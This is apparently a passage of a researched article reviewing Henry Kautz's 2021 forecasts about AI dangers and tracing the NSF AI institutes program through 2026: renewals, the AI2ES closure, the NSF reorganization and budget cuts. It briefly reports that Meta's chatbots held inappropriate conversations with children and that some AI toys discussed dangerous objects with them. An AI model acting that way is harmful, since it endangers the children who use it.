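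### Why he opposed popular restrictions

In the article, Kautz called most efforts to limit harmful uses of AI misguided. He opposed bans on police use of face recognition and doubted the case for banning autonomous weapons. He gave his reasoning in his slides, writing, "Threats most prominent in the news might not be the worst!" For each of three dangers that were getting attention, he named another that he considered greater.

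The first was face recognition. Kautz pointed out that phone apps already give away people's locations without any AI, and cited research he and two colleagues had done in 2012, which showed how to work out where people were from their friends' locations. He was more afraid of software that infers what people think. A model that combines someone's online activity with their physical movements can estimate their mood, beliefs and intentions.

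He explained that this would be useful to a dictatorship because repressing a whole ethnic or religious group is expensive, radicalizes people who might have stayed quiet, and brings pressure from abroad. Kautz illustrated the point with a re-education camp in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. With AI, a state could find and punish only the individuals who held forbidden opinions, and so avoid many of these problems.

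The same technology can help people, and Kautz has worked on such uses. In one study, he looked for signs of low self-esteem in young people's web searches. A ban on the method would have stopped that research too, which may partly explain why he dislikes broad bans.

His second pair was fake news and fake friends. He argued that artificial companions that win a person's trust are new, whereas propaganda is very old. In the article, he worried particularly about companies selling these companions to children.

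Kautz rejected the idea that ethical military use of AI requires a human "in the loop" to approve each attack. He cited Larry Lewis, who had advised the State Department on protecting civilians during the Obama administration and who argued in 2020 that AI might make war less dangerous for civilians. That possibility is a reason to use AI for tasks such as spotting civilians near a target, but it does not show that removing human approval would save lives, which supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons dispute. Kautz thought environmental harm was a greater danger than autonomous weapons, and gave the example of robots that make it possible to mine the deep sea floor. He added that AI plays a big part in defending the oceans.

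Even if Kautz ranked these dangers correctly, a government can act on more than one. Phones reveal people's locations, which is a reason to regulate location data but has little bearing on whether police should search a database of faces. His two kinds of surveillance are also connected. A state that has identified dissidents from their browsing still has to find them, and cameras that recognize faces would help. In the slides, Kautz proposed no rules for mind-reading software, artificial friends or seabed mining, so his ranking offers lawmakers little guidance on what to do instead.

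Kautz also dismissed the most discussed long-term danger from AI. In 2021 he believed that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, was nowhere near. By November 2026, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability, The Next Web reported.

### Face recognition since 2021

In the article, Kautz referred to "one reported case" of a wrongful arrest after a false match, but more had already been reported. An April 2021 news report, reproduced on TechYes, describes the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for 30 hours. It also mentions Michael Oliver, another Black man wrongly arrested in the city, and at least one case elsewhere.

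The number has since risen. Wessler, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), later counted at least seven such arrests in the United States, nearly all of Black people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* lists at least eight from a Washington Post investigation, which found that officers had built cases on uncorroborated matches. By June 2026 the count had reached 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026).

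The fifteenth was Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber whom police arrested over a crime in a Florida city he had never visited. He alleges that they concealed evidence of his innocence when they applied for the warrant. Police also arrested Kimberlee Williams, no relation to the Detroit case, for crimes in Maryland. The ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* (2026) explains that she was in Oklahoma when they were committed. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charges, but she had lost her job, and the ACLU of Georgia reports that she was still trying to recover five years later.

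The fifteen known cases show that the harm was not a single accident, and that officers kept making a similar mistake after the Detroit arrest had become national news. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police run and how many wrongful arrests have never come to light.

It is less clear from these arrests whether a ban is the right response. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, an article in the trade publication Biometric Update, notes that most face-recognition algorithms have shown bias in government tests but that the top-ranked ones now perform almost equally well across groups. Dillon, the man in the Florida case, is white. Better software should reduce false matches, but officers could still fail to check an alibi. Detroit's police department blamed "sloppy investigative work" for Robert Williams's arrest.

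One of the ACLU's demands in the Maryland case is that police stop making arrests based only on a face match and a person's agreement that the match looks right. An eyewitness's agreement adds little, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the suspect. Kautz was probably right that police could use the technology without routinely jailing the wrong people, but he underestimated how badly they would use it without firm rules.

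### Children and companion chatbots

Kautz's concern about artificial friends has held up much better. When he finished the article, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, few people had used a chatbot that could hold a convincing conversation. A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, which UT Austin cites, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52 percent used one at least a few times a month. Leaked documents showed that Meta had allowed its chatbots to have inappropriate conversations with children. There are now AI toys as well, and some have discussed dangerous objects with children.

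Parents have sued over the deaths of children who used companion chatbots. The chatbots have also prompted state laws, proposals in Congress and Federal Trade Commission inquiries, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions*. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) reports that China issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction in April 2026, and that they took effect on July 15.

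The evidence of exposure is much stronger than the evidence of how much harm the products cause. A survey of use cannot show whether lonely teenagers seek out chatbots or chatbots make teenagers lonelier, and a lawsuit begins with unproven allegations. *On AI and Children*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly calls it overbroad to claim that chatbots are causing a major decline in children's mental health, though it supports special attention to children because their minds are more vulnerable.

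Some proposed remedies are nevertheless severe. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) argues for treating AI companions as a public health issue, which would justify keeping them from minors as governments keep harmful medical products off the market. Kautz opposed a ban of this kind on police face recognition, but he considered the danger from AI companions serious.

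Kautz called these companions "fake friends", but Huntington, a professor of family law, argues that regulators should recognize that the relationship is real to the person who has it. A rule that suddenly cut off a teenager's companion could then itself do harm, even if the companion should never have been sold to children.

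## What became of the institutes after the first awards?

When Kautz left NSF in 2022, the program had 18 institutes. By July 2025 NSF and its partners had funded 29. The growth then stopped, at least for a time, and in September 2026 NSF had no competition open for new institutes. By then it had also declined to renew one of the original seven and abolished IIS, the division Kautz had run.

### From 18 institutes to 29

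Congress gave the program a basis in law with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, part of the annual defense authorization bill that took effect on January 1, 2021, when Congress overrode Trump's veto. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists an authorization of $1.055 billion for fiscal 2025 under the same defense law. An authorization permits spending but does not supply the money, so NSF still had to ask for funds every year.

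In 2023 NSF announced seven more institutes at a cost of $140 million, with money from five other federal bodies and IBM. It also brought back trustworthy AI, which it had dropped as a separate theme in its second call.

| Institute | Lead university | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Maryland | Trustworthy AI in law and society |
| ACTION | California, Santa Barbara | AI agents that help defend computer networks |
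| AI-CLIMATE | Minnesota | Farming, forestry and greenhouse gases |
| ARNI | Columbia | Links between AI and the study of the brain |
| AI-SDM | Carnegie Mellon | Decisions in disasters and public health |
| INVITE | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Persistence and collaboration in school |
| AI4ExceptionalEd | Buffalo | Screening children for speech and language difficulties |

Two astronomy institutes followed in 2024, with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, as a partner. In July 2025 NSF announced $100 million for five institutes, together with Intel and the bank Capital One. Three were renewals and two were new, one at Brown University on AI assistants and one at Cornell on materials. The money also paid for NSF AIVO, a hub at the University of California, Davis that connects the institutes. The hub put the network's staff and students at about 1,000 (NSF AIVO, 2025).

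The language of the announcements changed with the administration. In 2023 NSF presented the awards as part of a federal effort to address AI's risks, and stressed ethics and a diverse workforce. In 2025 it tied them to a White House plan for "global AI dominance". The research changed less, since three of the five 2025 awards continued projects NSF had first chosen in 2020.

The total of 29 includes every institute funded since 2020, even the one that lost its funding. NSF counts 22 for 2025 in its budget request because it leaves out the five agricultural institutes and the two new ones from that July.

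### Renewals, a closure and no open call

NSF's first awards, made in 2020, ran for five years and began to expire in 2025. In July 2025, NSF renewed three institutes: the Texas institute on machine learning, the Colorado institute on classrooms and the Illinois institute on molecules. It renewed MIT's physics institute in June 2026. USDA-NIFA funds two others, both in agriculture. The seventh, the University of Oklahoma's weather institute, known as AI2ES, did not get a second award.

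Amy McGovern, who directs AI2ES, learned of the decision from an email in June 2025. She told KALW (2025), a public radio station, that the institute had received $20 million and expected $20 million more. One of its projects helps rescuers reach sea turtles in a bay, which shortens the bay's closures and saves hundreds of thousands of dollars. Others deal with hail, hurricanes and poor visibility. FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* reports that McGovern said the decision "destroys AI2ES" and that the institute had a year to spend the rest of its grant.

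NSF gave no specific reason. It praised the early institutes and said that more awards were possible if Congress provided the money. The administration was then restricting research on environmental justice and proposing to close the research office of NOAA, the federal weather agency, but there is no evidence that either policy was the reason. AI2ES was the only 2020 winner under the Trustworthy AI theme, and NSF had featured it as an example of how to make AI that people can trust.

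AI4OPT, an optimization institute founded at Georgia Tech in 2021, won $20 million in September 2026 for another five years. *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), an article from Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports the renewal and describes the process. An institute applies by October of its fifth year, outside scientists review the proposal, and NSF takes about six months to decide. Reviewers may also see the institute's annual evaluation reports. The headline makes the program look weaker than it was, because the article overlooks the three renewals of 2025 and wrongly places AI4OPT in the first group.

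New teams had no open call to apply to. NSF's last call covered awards for fiscal 2024 and 2025, and Granted found no date for another. NSF may still issue one, since it described the institutes as "central" to its fundamental AI research in its fiscal 2027 budget request. The agency plans new investments in AI for science and in combining AI with quantum computing, to support the Genesis Mission, a federal project to speed up research with AI.

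### What the institutes have produced

When MIT's Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) announced its renewal, it reported more than 300 peer-reviewed papers and more than 200 software packages since 2020. Its funding will rise from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, according to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, and Boston University will join the four universities already taking part.

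Some of the work uses AI to do physics. The Large Hadron Collider produces far more data than physicists can store, so IAIFI's researchers develop methods that sort the collisions as they happen. Others study quarks and gluons, the particles inside protons and neutrons, by simulating them on a grid of points in space and time. These simulations take a great deal of computing power, and the group uses generative models, the kind of AI that also makes images, to speed them up.

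Other projects use physics to improve AI. The researchers build known symmetries into a neural network, so the network doesn't need thousands of examples to learn, for instance, that a rotated object is still the same object. This resembles NSF's 2019 request for ways to give a system knowledge in advance. MIT News reports that the resulting networks need less data and are easier to interpret.

IAIFI has also trained people. Eight postdoctoral fellows have finished its program, and three of them now have faculty positions. Nearly 600 people applied for about 100 places at its 2026 summer school. The institute also helped shape an MIT doctoral program in physics, statistics and data science that has awarded 20 degrees since 2021. Two established parts of MIT run that program, though, and deserve much of the credit.

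The other institutes' figures are harder to compare. AI4OPT reported more than 250 publications and 12 technology transfers. NSF says that more than 6,000 middle-school students and educators have benefited from the Colorado institute's tools and lessons, but that figure doesn't measure how much anyone learned. NSF also credits the Texas institute with work behind "major Google products", and in the same sentence names the image generators Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, neither of which is a Google product. The institute may well have influenced all of them, but NSF's sentence is poor evidence of how.

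These are the program's own accounts. The renewal reviews are more independent, because outside scientists judge the work and NSF can refuse to continue it, as it did with AI2ES. Published papers have also passed peer review. Alan Gerard, an outsider to AI2ES who spent about 35 years as a meteorologist at NOAA, told FedScoop that he valued the institute's efforts to make forecasts that forecasters would understand and trust. He called the loss of its students a "serious concern" for the agency.

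For the program as a whole, NSF reports 334 participating academic institutions, 521 other partners and $41 million from sources other than NSF in 2025. It gives the number of participants for every other center program in the same table but not for this one, explaining that it lacks metrics suited to such large and complex institutes. The omission is surprising after five years, since training is one of the program's main purposes.

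### TRAILS and ARIA

TRAILS, the trustworthy AI institute at Maryland, began in 2023 with money from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It set out to study what trust in AI looks like, whether people can trust the existing technical remedies, and which policies could keep AI trustworthy. Its researchers planned to use participatory design, in which the people a system will affect help decide how it should work.

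This is harder than checking weather forecasts. If a system advises officials on who should receive a benefit, people may disagree about the right answer, and more data will not settle the disagreement. Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, said that the ability to measure AI's trustworthiness and its effects on society was "limited", and hoped TRAILS would help.

TRAILS may be vulnerable because of its goals. In its 2023 announcement, NSF promised attention to human rights and to communities "whose voices have been marginalized". The second Trump administration has since barred NSF from funding research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. NSF still listed TRAILS among the centers it supported in fiscal 2025. The institute's first five years end around 2028.

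ARIA, the new institute at Brown, is meant to develop AI assistants that are safer and adapt to each user. According to NSF AIVO, the assistants should understand context and respond in "socially and emotionally smart ways". Such assistants would be close to the artificial friends that worried Kautz. An assistant that recognizes distress could direct someone to support, but the same ability could keep a lonely teenager talking for hours. A university is a good place for this research because it has less reason than a company to maximize use, but it can't control what companies do with the published methods.

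### The end of IIS

IIS no longer exists as a division. Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* listed it among the divisions NSF intended to eliminate and noted that division directors would lose their titles. NSF announced the reorganization on December 15, 2025. The American Educational Research Association's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria* (2026) describes how the agency replaced its divisions with clusters of sections.

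NSF (2026) told computer scientists in a letter that CISE now had five thematic sections and an office for shared computing infrastructure. Computing and AI Foundations is probably the closest match to IIS's work on AI, while another section handles large centers. NSF promised that researchers would find their familiar programs "in their logical location".

NSF also gave program officers more say over how many reviews a proposal needs. This should speed up decisions, and it leaves more to one official's judgment. *National Science Board Convenes* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioral science societies, reported that NSF had lost more than 35 percent of its workforce. In April 2026 Trump dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which governs the agency, and the seats were still empty in July.

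NSF's terminology changed after Trump signed Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", on September 29, 2026. On its *Super Intelligence* page, NSF explains that it is replacing its usual term, AI, in its communications "as directed". It now calls the AI section Computing and SI Foundations. The institutes had kept "AI" in their name on NSF's page, but the agency now describes itself as having funded "super intelligence research since the early 1960s". NSF is using the term for the whole field, including 1960s programs that played checkers poorly, so the new wording doesn't indicate that the research has changed.

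### Kautz's forecast and the federal budget

Kautz did not expect a third AI winter, because he thought AI had become too useful for its funders to abandon. The table compares that forecast with NSF's budget. The totals come from *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing for a July hearing, and the AI figures come from NSF's budget request.

| Fiscal year | NSF in total | NSF spending on AI |
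|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $9.06 billion | $965 million (planned) |
| 2026 | $8.75 billion | not yet set when NSF made its request |
| 2027, White House request | $3.96 billion | $655 million |

The forecast held through 2025. NSF had reported $701.8 million for AI in 2021, so spending rose by more than a third if the agency counted the same way in both years. NSF's web page still lists "over $700 million each year", and *NSF Brief February 2026* (2026), from AAU, an association of research universities, repeats the number. That figure may be out of date.

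Congress cut NSF's total budget by about 3 percent for 2026. The White House's request for 2027 would cut far more and take AI funding below its 2021 level. Under that request, NSF estimates that it could fund only 7 percent of competitive proposals, down from 18 percent. Congress decides the final budget, and it rejected a much smaller cut to NSF in Trump's first term.

Even under this request, AI would do better than most of NSF's research. Its budget would fall by 32 percent between 2025 and 2027, while the agency's would fall by 56 percent. Kautz was right that AI's usefulness would protect it, but only relative to other research. In his history of the field, governments withdrew money because AI had disappointed them. The administration that proposed this cut calls AI a national priority, so academic AI research could lose NSF funding even while the government still values AI.

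### Are the institutes large enough to matter?

Anthropic, a leading AI company, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate it takes in $4 million, a typical institute's yearly budget, about every half hour, and $700 million in less than four days. Revenue is not research spending, but the company has also committed about $895 billion to future costs, mostly for computing.

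No institute can train a model to compete with that, and the program spreads its money thinly. NSF counts 22 institutes, which involve an average of 15 academic institutions each. Split evenly, $4 million a year would give each institution about $260,000, enough for a few graduate students. In practice, some probably receive nothing and others much more. The institutes also work on very different subjects, from farm labor to the origins of the universe, so success at one does little to help the others.

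NSF has backed some larger projects. Zegura, the acting head of CISE, reported on one led by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, to build open AI models and tools for science. NSF is contributing $75 million and the chip maker NVIDIA $77 million. In August 2026 NSF also announced $100 million for regional hubs that will give researchers and students access to computing power that a single institute's budget can't cover.

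The universities' association argues that federal research money keeps the United States ahead of China. This is a weak argument for the institutes, because they cannot afford to compete in building the most capable models. A better argument is that they train students. At Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, AI2ES supported about 50 students, ten of them from a community college, and companies seldom pay to train people that early. Companies still benefit, because part of the public money pays for people they later hire, including some of IAIFI's fellows.

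The case for the institutes is strongest where the results are valuable but hard to sell. A tool that screens every child for speech difficulties would mostly serve public schools, and a company has little reason to study whether people should trust its own product. The case is less clear for weather, because private firms already do much of the work on AI forecasting. Gerard expected NOAA to rely more on those firms once AI2ES was gone, and doubted that the agency could easily build a replacement.
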